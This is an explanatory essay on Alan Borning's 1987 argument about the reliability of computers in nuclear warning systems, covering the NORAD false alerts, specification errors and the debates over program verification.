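# Alan Borning on the limits of software verification and testing for military systems

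## Borning's question and the systems he examined

Alan Borning is an American computer scientist who joined the University of Washington in 1980 and is now an emeritus professor there. He is known mainly for his work on constraint programming, in which the programmer states relationships that must hold (for example, that one line stays twice as long as another) and the computer keeps them true. In the 1980s he also asked how far it is safe to rely on the computers inside nuclear command and control systems. A command and control system here means the sensors, computers, communications and procedures by which leaders learn of an attack and direct their forces. His fullest answer is *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery.

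The article grew out of a graduate seminar at Washington in autumn 1982. Borning took an early version to the fourth congress of the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, and the organization's *IPPNW Report* printed it in October 1984. The magazine *Computers and People* ran an adaptation in its January–February 1985 issue. By then he was active in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a US association incorporated in 1983 whose first concern was the use of computers in warfare. Several CPSR members helped with the 1987 text. A shorter chapter with the same title, *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, later appeared in the book *Breakthrough*.

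In Computers and People, Borning claimed only "room for doubt" about the reliability of military computers, but he called the nuclear policy of launch-on-warning "simply not an acceptable policy". By 1987 he described the doubt as "considerable" and had replaced the flat verdict on policy with several pages on what officials had said. The 1987 article also draws on Brian Cantwell Smith's 1985 paper on the limits of correctness and extends the argument to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that President Reagan announced in 1983.

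Much of the argument concerns what engineers can establish about a program before anyone depends on it. They start from a specification, a written statement of what the system should do. For a warning system, it might require that a certain combination of satellite and radar reports produce a certain message on a general's screen. Program verification is a mathematical proof that the program satisfies its specification, which must be written in a formal language for this purpose. Such a proof covers every input the specification describes. Testing, in which engineers run the program and compare the results with the specification, covers only the inputs they try. According to Borning, a typical military contract of the time required a test for every item in the specification. He wanted more demanding tests, with the whole system running under the actual conditions of use it was built for.

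### How the warning system worked

The centre of the US system was NORAD, a joint US–Canadian command headquartered inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Satellites watched for the infrared glow of missile engines and could detect a launch within seconds, though people saw the processed data only some minutes later. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain then looked for the missiles. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, and Borning wrote that radar would detect it within 15 minutes of launch. Submarines could fire from much closer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, gives the warning time for such launches as three to seven minutes with a 1960s radar system.

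Using infrared and radar together gave officers two physically different kinds of evidence. Senators Hart and Goldwater called this cross-check a fundamental feature of the design in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), the Senate report that became Borning's main source. Sensors sent data on submarine missiles directly to four command posts, including NORAD itself, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) near Omaha, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Data from the other sensors went first to NORAD, whose computers sent the results on. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, counted 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions in the NORAD system.

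Officers regularly held conference calls to deal with doubtful signals. The lowest level, the Missile Display Conference, met 1,544 times in 1979 for routine reasons and another 78 times over detections of possible threats to North America. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior officers; Hart and Goldwater list four for 1979 and 1980. The Missile Attack Conference, which would bring in the president, had never met.

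### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. According to Borning, a test tape of simulated attack data had been loaded into a NORAD computer that was connected, through human error, to the live warning system. The false alert lasted six minutes. Ten fighters took off from bases in the northern United States and Canada, and officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference.

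Declassified records support the outline of Borning's account but make the cause less certain. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing attack-simulation software on its own warning computers, and the simulated data reached the regular display by a route that investigators could not reproduce, so the cause was not simply that someone had loaded the wrong tape. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, told the Air Force in March 1980 that he was unsure whether a human error, a computer error or both had caused it. Borning's label, "human operator error", is therefore more definite than the evidence supports. His account also omits that the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president. According to a later National Security Archive posting, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD took eight minutes, rather than six, to reach its conclusion.

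This alarm was hard to dismiss from the displays alone. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that they showed the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles, which earlier false warnings had not. The best evidence against it was that the other warning systems showed no launches. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recalled in a memoir that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from ringing President Carter when he heard this. The story is second-hand, and its figure of 2,200 missiles does not match the 1,400 in the archive's posting, so its details deserve some caution. NORAD's briefers told Senator Hart that they had thought a false warning highly probable almost from the start.

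They also told him that NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests but had not received the money. After the alert, the Air Force found the money for a new off-site test facility, the cost of which the GAO put at $16 million.

### 3 and 6 June 1980

At 1:26 a.m. Omaha time on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no indication of any launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the alert crews, about 100 B-52 crews by Borning's count, to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon's screen then showed submarine-launched missiles. Land-based missile crews went to a higher state of alert, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii. According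 to Borning, the alert was cancelled after three minutes and 12 seconds.

Borning's sequence differs slightly from that of Hart and Goldwater, who give no total duration. Borning says the bomber crews moved after all these indications had arrived. The senators say the order came shortly after the first one, and that the crews had shut down their engines again before the indications of intercontinental missiles appeared. In their account, the crews reacted faster and on less evidence. Borning also describes the Threat Assessment Conference as three minutes of discussion about whether the attack was real. The senators report that every command post already thought the data was false, and that the Pentagon's duty officer convened the conference to close the incident. The aircraft in Hawaii took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference had already started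 the procedure.

NORAD then left the equipment in the same configuration, hoping the error would recur. It did, at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and SAC crews started their engines a second time. A White House memorandum from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the president's command aircraft did not move and that the matter did not escalate to a Threat Assessment Conference. The GAO lists one for that day, probably in error, since the senators' list has none either.

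The fault lay in how NORAD checked its communication lines. It continuously sent the other command posts filler messages in the same form as a real attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A circuit chip failed in the machine that prepared the messages for transmission, and some of the zeros changed. Borning writes that random digits replaced them. Hart and Goldwater write more exactly that the digit was a 2, and that the field it appeared in and the command post that received it varied at random, so zero missiles could become 2 or 200. The messages carried none of the standard error-detecting codes, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Despite this diagnosis, NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again, according to a July 1980 memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, which the National Security Archive reproduces.

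Officers disbelieved the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different things. The simulated attack of 1979 had been coherent and had appeared at several posts at once, so officers then could rely only on the sensors to tell that it was false. Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite mistake, that the same people might not have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

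In both years, the false data came from testing. In 1979 it came from a simulation that was being tested, and in 1980 it came from a corrupted line check. It appeared again on 6 June 1980 because engineers were trying to reproduce the fault on the live system.

Opinions differ on how dangerous the false warnings were. Borning judged that the United States was "nowhere near" launching its missiles, and the two senators agreed. The GAO thought the warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and it testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right, since sending bombers up too early is a premature reaction but still many steps from a missile launch. Borning's two reasons for calm both depend on having minutes to spare. The procedures gave people enough time to notice a computer error, and an independent set of sensors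 had to confirm an attack.

### Launch-on-warning

Launch-on-warning means firing retaliatory missiles on sensor evidence, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate only after confirming it. Planners were drawn to launch-on-warning because missiles had become accurate enough to threaten even hardened silos, and a country that fired on warning could empty its silos before the warheads arrived. Borning cites a reported accuracy of 350 metres for a newer Soviet missile, compared with 1,400 metres for an older one.

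Launch-on-warning allows a false alert to start a war by itself. Under a policy of riding out the attack, a false alert caused by a bad chip wastes some fuel and disrupts some sleep, unless the other side reacts to the bombers. Under launch-on-warning, the people who caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 would have had to do so within a 30-minute missile flight, minus the time needed to process the satellite data, send launch orders and get the missiles away. Borning expected that any government adopting the policy would switch it on only in a crisis. He wrote that the government would then be admitting that it distrusted the warning system, yet activating the policy when the greatest caution was needed.

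The physicist Richard Garwin had argued in 1979 that a safe version was possible. Satellites alone would trigger the launch of about 50 missiles, which would stay unarmed until they received a coded command in flight. Garwin calculated that even with 1,000 stray signals arriving every minute, accidental firings would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic as "correct in a narrow sense" but called it most misleading. It covers only the chance that noise imitates a launch code, and leaves out the loss of the second kind of sensor and the Soviet response to 50 missiles on their way. I think most readers of the June 1980 record would find Borning's argument stronger, since the failed chip produced false warnings of incoming missiles without forging a code.

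In 1987 it was hard to establish whether the United States already had a policy of launch on warning. Generals described it as an option, but Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, testified that US forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning". Records released later partly support Blair's view. The National Security Archive (2019) documents how launch-on-warning and launch-under-attack postures entered the US war plan under Carter and Reagan.

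### What Borning claimed and what he conceded

Borning asked whether either superpower could responsibly adopt weapons and policies that assume computers will work without failure. He answered no because he saw "considerable doubt that adequate reliability can be achieved", though he did not try to prove that failures would occur. He added that a system whose failure could help start a nuclear war must meet a higher standard than any other computer system, because the disaster would be so great. In effect, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on the computers. But Borning set no figure for "adequate", so someone who trusts the human checks can share all his doubts about the computers and still think the whole system good enough.

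Borning conceded that a nuclear war caused by an isolated computer or operator error was "probably not a primary risk" compared with other dangers. He feared a combination of international crisis, mutually reinforcing alerts, faulty design and human mistakes. He also thought that ordinary good engineering would bring substantial improvements. NORAD was running computers designed in the 1960s, and in a 1977 exercise only 38 per cent of attempts to use the military's worldwide command computer network succeeded. When a journalist asked the general in charge of NORAD's combat operations to demonstrate the special telephone to the Pentagon, the general picked it up and nothing happened, because he did not know that he had to dial 0 for the operator.

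Newer machines, error-detecting codes and better training could deal with problems like these. They would have done little to prevent the false alert of October 1960, when NORAD's system reported the rising moon as a missile attack because nobody had thought of the moon when writing the specification.

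## How a specification can be wrong

The moon alert was Borning's main example of what he considered the hardest problem in building command and control software, which is working out what the system should do. He thought that known methods could prevent many of the errors programmers make later, when they turn a specification into a design and then into code. Modular design and automated tools help, and proofs might one day help more. But all of these methods start from the specification. If it leaves out something the system needs, careful programmers will reproduce the omission, and a proof will show only that the code matches the specification.

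Borning mentions two properties that engineers may be able to prove about a specification on its own: that it does not contradict itself, and that it gives an action for every input in some stated set. A radar specification might tell the computer to report a missile whenever a strong echo crosses a low beam and then a higher one. This rule would pass both checks, because it is consistent and covers every echo, but the computer would still report the rising moon as a missile. Borning places questions such as "Are there external events that we just didn't think of?" outside formal systems. A proof can use only the terms in the specification, and these cannot include an event that its writers never thought of.

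### The moonrise alert

In October 1960 the US Air Force was bringing into service the first station of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), at Thule in Greenland. Ray explains in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* that each scanning radar sent out two fans of energy, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7. A climbing missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would estimate its path. On 5 October, days after the station began operating, the moon crossed the lower fan and, about 20 minutes later, the upper one. The display at NORAD went to alarm level five, the highest at the time.

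Radar measures distance by timing echoes. A missile at the limit of the radar's range, 2,500 nautical miles, would return an echo in about three hundredths of a second. The echo from the moon, 240,000 miles away, took 2.6 seconds, according to *Time*'s *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the engineer Brainerd Holmes. Echoes that late arrived among the echoes of later pulses and looked on the screens like much nearer objects. *Reaching for the Moon* remarked that the radars had "worked up to every specification" and, on this occasion, had worked too well.

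Borning's version adds that the system reported the attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. Borning and Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, both cite Edmund Berkeley's book *The Computer Revolution*. Smith's notes trace Berkeley's account to newspaper stories of December 1960. The percentage does not appear in Smith's paper, in Ray's history, or in Berkeley's 1985 retelling for *Computers and People*. Wright (2015) repeats it in *The Moon and Nuclear War*. Someone may have used the figure to explain what level five meant, in which case the computer never calculated it. The figure is weak evidence of the certainty the system assigned to the attack, though Borning's argument does not depend on it.

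His other claim, that nobody had thought about the moon, is at best partly right. The Air Force's requirement of November 1957 called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Its planners had therefore considered which natural objects might cause false alarms, but their list was incomplete. The moon was already known to reflect radar, since US Army engineers had bounced signals off it in 1946. It is unclear whether anyone at RCA, the main contractor, suggested that it might cause a false alarm.

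The decision to run an unfinished system may also be partly to blame. The full design included tracking radars, which would follow a suspicious object and reduce false alarms. To stay within a spending limit, the Air Force opened Thule without one, and crews began building the first that same month. With a tracker, the operators might have recognised the moon by its slow, steady climb.

Accounts also differ on how much alarm there was. Time, which had a reason to dramatise the event, describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on runways. Ray reports that NORAD's staff treated the warning as false because the computer predicted no impacts, but Ray was writing for the Air Force's own Air Defense Command, and the Air Force had a reason to play down the alarm. In Berkeley's retelling, the duty officer refused to panic and telephoned Thule. Smith adds that the Soviet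 leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York, which made an attack implausible. All the accounts agree that people caught the mistake.

Engineers then stopped echoes from the moon reaching the computer. More false alarms came from vehicles driving near the antennas and from maintenance crews' signal generators. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms at both Thule and the second station, in Alaska, until engineers modified the system again in July 1961. The satellites are arguably a better example for Borning than the moon, because the Air Force had drawn up its 1957 requirement within weeks of the launch of Sputnik and its contractors still delivered a system that confused satellites with missiles. But the staff found all these problems within about a year by running the radars, and Borning accepted that routine operation would quickly expose an error like overlooking the moon.

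Borning also cited the Gemini V spacecraft, which came down 100 miles from its intended landing point in 1965 because a programmer had ignored the earth's motion around the sun. Because of that motion, the earth turns through nearly 361 degrees between one noon and the next, and a program that assumes 360 will put the landing site in the wrong place. In another of his examples, operators shut down five nuclear reactors in 1979 after someone found an error in a program for predicting earthquake damage. The program added up a set of positive and negative numbers when it should have ignored the signs, so loads of 5 and −5 would come to 0 instead of 10. Borning was unsure whether to call this a mistake in the specification or in the program, since there was probably no separate specification.

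### Smith's argument about models

Smith, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wanted to explain why a proof would not have caught the error involving the moon. He began with how people design programs. They form a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world that concerns them, and write the program in its terms. The designers of a drug-delivery system might represent a patient's absorption rate as a number proportional to body weight. The engineers who put metal detectors under roads to control traffic lights assumed that vehicles contain plenty of metal, so cyclists sometimes have trouble getting a green light.

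Every model leaves things out, and Smith thinks it has to. Nobody could work with a drug model that included everything true of a patient, such as their taste in music. But when a machine acts, it can affect things the model leaves out. A patient who takes the drug may have an allergy that the designers ignored. People can learn from such results that their model was wrong, but only if they can observe what happened and the harm is tolerable.

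Smith then says that nobody has a theory that would tell designers whether a model fits the world well enough. Logicians use model theory to study how descriptions correspond to a model, but it doesn't cover how well the model matches the world. He makes a partial exception for mathematics, whose subject matter consists of abstract structures.

The argument also applies to people. Smith thought that a person with a few seconds to decide whether to launch missiles should make us uneasy for much the same reasons as a computer would, because human reasoning also uses partial models. He suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

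### Relative consistency

Designers base the specification and the program on the same model. A proof of correctness shows that the program matches the specification, but not that the model is any good. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call this relative consistency rather than "correctness", a word he considered somewhere between "misleading and immoral".

Borning's example is a program for factoring numbers. Its specification is that, given a number C, it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets this specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, since 1 × 14 = 14, but the programmer forgot to rule out 1. If the specification also required that neither A nor B be 1, the program could still return −1 and −14, and a new proof would be just as sound. Also requiring A and B to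 be positive whole numbers rules out that answer, but then 13 has no answer, and nobody has specified what the program should do with it.

Smith grants that attempting a proof is worthwhile, because people have to spell out their assumptions and often find mistakes along the way.

The term "relative consistency" slightly understates what a correctness proof shows. Two statements are consistent if they can both be true, whereas a correctness proof shows that one follows from the other. Borning overstates the result when he writes that a proof shows the program and the specification to be "equivalent", since many different programs can satisfy one specification. For example, a program that returned 2 and 7 would have met Smith's first version just as well as the one that returned 1 and 14. Neither inaccuracy damages the argument, because a proof that the program implies the specification still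 does not establish anything about the world outside them.

Everyday objects are no easier to specify than numbers. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that keeps its contents between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, uses no more than 200 watts, costs less than $100 to make and holds half a cubic metre. A supplier could meet those terms with a cold plastic bag, or with a machine that weighs more than a ton or flings projectiles when someone opens the door. The buyer could keep adding clauses indefinitely. The contract also rejects good refrigerators, because the temperature will be wrong if a customer unplugs one or runs a toaster inside it. To deal with such cases, the buyer would also have to specify how people will use the machine. Human readers fill these gaps with common sense, which Smith thought computers of the time lacked.

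In a military system it can also be hard to say whose intention the specification should capture. Smith describes a chain that starts with a public that wants peace. The president takes this to mean a strong defence, and the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. The weapons designers want systems to monitor radar signals, a computer company agrees to recognise six radar patterns, and a technician writes a program that distinguishes two volts from four. The technician's program may be perfect, but most of the possible errors are further up the chain.

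### What Borning took from Smith

In 1987 Borning suggested "proof of relative consistency" as a better name and referred readers to Smith for a full discussion. He could not have borrowed the whole argument from Smith, because his own article in Computers and People had appeared in the January–February 1985 issue. Smith prepared his paper for a congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in Budapest, which opened on 28 June 1985.

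That article already contains the central point. Borning explains that a proof of correctness relates one formal description to another, asks how anyone knows "that the specification describes what one wants", and adds that there may be events nobody anticipated. His examples are the moon and a flock of geese that had caused a false alert in the 1950s. The article does not use the term "relative consistency", mention Gemini V, or state that some questions lie outside formal systems. It also does not list faulty specifications among the sources of failure, though by 1987 Borning called them "perhaps the most pernicious". Both men belonged to CPSR and may have discussed these ideas earlier, so the texts cannot show who had them first.

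Borning had said that designers forget things. Smith mainly added an explanation, arguing that designers would have to leave things out even if they had perfect memories. Borning used little of this theory. His own reason for doubt was the complexity of command and control, which makes it "unrealistic" to expect anyone to foresee every circumstance. His claim is more modest than Smith's and easier to defend, because it does not require a view about all models.

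### Garwin's calculation and expert systems

Garwin's defence of launch-on-warning shows how correct arithmetic can mislead when the model is too narrow. He assumes a thousand stray signals a minute, or about 526 million a year. A 20-digit launch code has 10²⁰ possible values, so the chance that one of these signals will match it in a given year is about 5 in a trillion. If a match would kill everyone, someone with 35 years left to live would lose about a tenth of a second of life on average, which is close to Garwin's figure. He actually proposed two codes, one to arm the warhead and one to fire the missile, which would make the chance even smaller.

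But if officers believed a false warning and sent the real code, the missiles would accept it. Screens at US command posts showed false attacks three times in the seven months from November 1979 to June 1980. Most such alarms would never lead to a launch order, but even if only one in a million did, the risk would be far greater than 5 in a trillion. Bad sensor data was one reason Garwin wanted the missiles to fly unarmed. But he didn't quantify that risk, so his tenth of a second is a poor measure of the whole system's safety.

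Borning raised a similar objection to expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed the Strategic Computing Initiative, a five-year, $600 million programme. Its plans included a battle management system that would monitor incoming information and suggest courses of action. Borning expected this system to give useful answers only in situations the experts had foreseen. He also warned that computer systems typically give no sign that they have passed the limits of their abilities, so an officer might receive a confident recommendation for a situation that no rule fitted. This is a reasonable prediction, but he gave no example of an expert system failing in this way.

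### Replies and evidence

In *Limiting Program Verification*, one of the more careful replies to Smith, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (1996) denies that every program depends on a simplified imitation of the world. A scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel is an imitation, and it differs from the real aircraft in size and material. Someone who counts five oranges in a bowl states one true thing about the bowl without imitating it. Leaving things out does not by itself make a description false, just as "my jacket is red" can be true without mentioning the jacket's size.

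Ladkin also raises against Smith an old objection to John Locke's theory of perception. If people could reach the world only through models, they could never tell whether a model resembled it, so if they can tell, they have some direct access to the world and could describe it directly in the specification. Smith's remarks on action partly answer this objection, because people test their models by acting on them and seeing what happens. Such testing works for refrigerators and traffic lights, but it offers little reassurance about a system whose first informative mistake might be a nuclear war.

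The two also disagree about human operators. Ladkin proposes a conditional specification, which states how the system will behave if the operators follow their instructions. His proposal had some practical basis, since he had formally specified parts of the flight crew manual for the Airbus A320. Smith had anticipated this approach and thought it would lead designers to prove the wrong thing. They would prove that a certain line rises by three volts, when the public wants to know that missiles will fly only if an attack is real. Ladkin concedes that it is harder to make sure operators follow their instructions, but he treats that as a separate problem from the rigour of the specification.

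His reply is effective against Smith's most sweeping claims. Some requirements, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, can be shown to be right, and a program can then be proved to meet them. But Ladkin agrees that requirements are the logical weak point of most systems, and he names the missile warning system as one where nobody can establish precisely that the requirements match what its users intend. Borning needed no more than that. (The philosopher James Fetzer's better-known attack on verification, in 1988, concerned a different gap, between a program as a mathematical object and the physical machine that runs it.)

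Error counts offer some support for Borning's view that specification is the hardest part. In 1993 Robyn Lutz published a study of 387 software errors that engineers had found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft came most often from written requirements that differed from what the system needed and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, has argued more broadly that most accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes.

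The engineers in Lutz's study caught the errors in testing, so her study shows where dangerous errors come from but not how many survive into use. Leveson draws heavily on aerospace, where programmers work to high standards, and this probably raises the share of accidents that begin with the requirements. The counts also depend on how each failure is classified, which can be disputed. When a chip failed at NORAD in June 1980, Borning pointed out that one could blame the hardware or, equally, the designers, whose system sent such critical data without any error checks.

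## What a proof of correctness shows

A program may fail to meet even a good specification. A proof of correctness is meant to show that the program does meet it, by reasoning about the program's text without running it. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed the standard method in the late 1960s. The prover writes down a precondition, which must hold before the program starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it stops, and then shows that whenever the precondition is met, the postcondition will be too.

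Smith's faulty factoring program, which always answers with 1 and the number itself, is short enough to prove in full:

- Precondition: C is a whole number.
- Program: set A to 1, then set B to C.
- Postcondition: A × B = C.

The proof works backwards. If A × B = C holds after the program sets B to C, then A × C = C must hold just before that step. If that holds after the program sets A to 1, then 1 × C = C must hold at the start, which is true for every whole number. The program therefore meets its specification for all whole numbers, including those nobody will ever try. Loops take more work because the prover must find a statement that stays true on every pass and show that the loop ends.

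Borning, whose word "equivalent" overstates such a result, gets it right a page earlier, where he writes that the program "meets" its specification.

### What researchers could prove in 1985

Smith put the limit for proofs of correctness at programs of several hundred lines, although recent papers had dealt with small operating systems and compilers. According to a Defense Department study he cites, SDI would need at least ten million lines. Borning similarly held that researchers could prove simple compilers correct, but were far from able to do so for programs as complex as those that analysed satellite data in real time. He was more positive about proofs of a design rather than a finished program. Engineers were already using these to show, for instance, that secret information could not flow the wrong way inside a computer.

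The software engineer David Parnas had worked on military programs, including more than eight years on real-time software for aircraft. In June 1985 he resigned from the panel advising the SDI on computing and enclosed eight short essays with his letter. In the essay on verification, in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he reported that the proved programs he had seen were "well under 500 lines". They carried out neatly defined mathematical tasks and avoided side effects, which practical programs depend on. He had never seen a proof of anything like a model of the earth's gravity field. SDI software would also have to keep working after an enemy had destroyed some of the system's equipment. In 20 years Parnas had seen one attempt to prove that a program would survive a hardware failure, and its assumptions were extremely unrealistic.

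He found it "inconceivable" that anyone could convincingly prove even a small portion of the SDI software correct. Better tools might eventually deal with length, but he also argued that proofs are reliable when they are small, polished and carefully read, and that only the author would read proofs of this software. He added that nobody had a trustworthy specification to prove the software against.

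### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had made the complaint about unread proofs six years earlier, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). The paper began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Published proofs often contain mistakes. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Other mathematicians catch such errors by reading a proof, restating it in their own terms, generalising it and using it in their own work.

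A proof about a program gets none of this attention. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who feeds 300 lines into an automatic verifier and returns to find 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody will read the proof, so the programmer has to take the result on faith. The specifications of real systems change daily or even hourly, and De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think that a proof would carry over to a program that differed by a single line. Some supporters of verification had replied that the effort was worthwhile at least for missile systems, but De Millo and colleagues answered that high stakes do not make the task any more possible.

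They also feared overconfidence. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling errors at run time because they did not expect verified programs to have any.

*Communications of the ACM* printed letters about the article that November under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Many readers were delighted with the article, but Leslie Lamport, then at SRI International, objected that a general election cannot decide whether a theorem is correct. He compared programmers who only test with geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by trying it on some diagrams.

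Another correspondent had done what De Millo and colleagues said nobody would do, and rushed to a colleague's office with a piece of a verification. The colleague could not work out why a certain program for sorting 100 numbers ever stops. The program swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order and usually steps back after a swap, so its position in the list, I, wanders up and down. The correspondent was a mile down the motorway when the answer came. Let U be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order. Then 2U − I + 99 never drops below zero, and it falls on every pass:

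| What happens on the pass | Change in U | Change in I | Change in 2U − I + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap, step forward | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Swap at the start of the list, step forward | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Swap elsewhere, step back | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A whole number cannot keep falling without going below zero, so the program must stop. With 100 numbers, U is at most 4,950, so the program makes fewer than 10,000 passes.

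The story is a good one, but it concerns one informal idea about a dozen lines of code. The letter's stronger argument is that programmers trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces, and could come to trust a verifier in the same way. The letter also explains how to divide the work for a main program with n subroutines into n + 1 proofs, so that a change to one part leaves most of the other proofs intact.

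Later work largely supports this reply. Researchers now write long proofs with proof assistants, programs that accept a step only if it follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Readers still have to trust the proof assistant and understand the theorem, but they don't have to read the proof. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to memory and hardware). The proof used some 200,000 lines to cover about 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of program, compared with the 67 or so that De Millo and colleagues had imagined. During the work, the team found 144 defects in code it had already tested.

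Xavier Leroy's CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, provides a different kind of evidence because outsiders tried hard to break it. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that they had fed randomly generated programs to C compilers and found hundreds of errors in the ordinary ones. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case in which CompCert's proved middle stages translated a program wrongly, though they did find mistakes elsewhere in it. Evidence also goes against the prediction that proofs could not survive change. *Microcode Verification* describes proofs about an industrial processor, compatible with the 64-bit chips in ordinary PCs, that were done while its specification and design were still changing.

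So the argument from unread proofs has not held up well, and the argument from size is weaker than it was. Parnas's "inconceivable" now looks too strong as a claim about length, since seL4 is about as long as a small portion of a defence system. But seL4 took around 20 person-years, and a system of ten million lines would be more than a thousand times as long. Kernels and compilers are also unusually well suited to proof, because programmers broadly agree on what a kernel or compiler should do.

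### Abstract programs and physical machines

Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had given the wrong reason for a correct conclusion. His objection would apply even if everyone had read the proof and believed it. Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures. A program running on a computer, however, is part of a chain of physical causes, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

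In June 1980, for example, a failed chip at NORAD caused screens in Omaha to show missiles that did not exist. A sound proof that the message program always put zeros in the field for the number of missiles would not have prevented this.

In March 1989, ten computer scientists replied to Fetzer's article in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), calling it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They wrote that nobody in the field promised absolute certainty about running machines, and that Fetzer had ignored a large body of proofs about compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that these proofs could not be conclusive either, because compilers and hardware are also physical things when they run. He admitted that one of his sentences, on assembly language, might be "literally false", but denied attacking a straw man, saying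 his target was what Hoare had written.

Both sides can quote Hoare in support. He wrote that people can in principle discover all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" from its text, by deduction alone. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out in a letter published in February 1990 that critics kept omitting the quoted phrase, which makes the claim conditional on the machine. In 1986 Hoare also listed some grand principles about programming, then admitted that all the actual evidence was against them. But in a passage quoted in the online discussion *program correctness proofs*, he calls proof "technically, a completely reliable method" of ensuring correctness. Fetzer was attacking claims that a leading figure had actually made, though he left out some of the qualifications.

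The quarrel was partly about the magazine's decision to publish Fetzer's article. The editor in chief, Peter Denning, defended the decision and explained that Rob Kling, the editor responsible, had obtained four reviews and taken Fetzer through four rounds of revision. Kling had also been the area editor for Borning's article. Peter Neumann, whom Borning had thanked for his help, signed the letter, and so did Nancy Leveson, who traces most software accidents to flawed requirements. Evidently, people could share Borning's worries about specifications and still think Fetzer's attack on verification was unfair.

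In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise treated verification as a branch of applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge proves something about a mathematical model, and the result applies to the bridge as far as the model fits it. A proof of a program likewise concerns a model of a computer. Barwise thought that Fetzer saw the difference between the model and the computer, and that Fetzer's opponents tended to blur it. He agreed with Fetzer that the proof gives no certainty about the machine, but he still thought it was useful, because people build computers and understand them well, so models of computers are in "above average shape".

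This verdict seems right, and later experience fits it. The machine does sometimes depart from the model. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change bits in the rows next to it. This happened in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, and a proof that assumes memory keeps its contents cannot rule it out. Yang and colleagues found a milder case in CompCert, which sometimes produced an instruction for one type of processor with a number too large for the space available, because the formal description of the processor had left out the limit. But engineers can correct such a description once they notice the mistake, and they can test a chip millions of times before anyone depends on it.

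### Where the mistakes remain

Barwise was much less hopeful about the rest of the system. He distinguished the correctness of a program from that of a computer system, which has to work in the world, among people. Proving a system correct would require a reliable model of its surroundings and users as well as the computer, and he cited Smith on how hard such models are to get. He added that with air traffic control or SDI, people may not be around after a failure to improve the model. His essay therefore weakens Fetzer's objection and strengthens Borning's.

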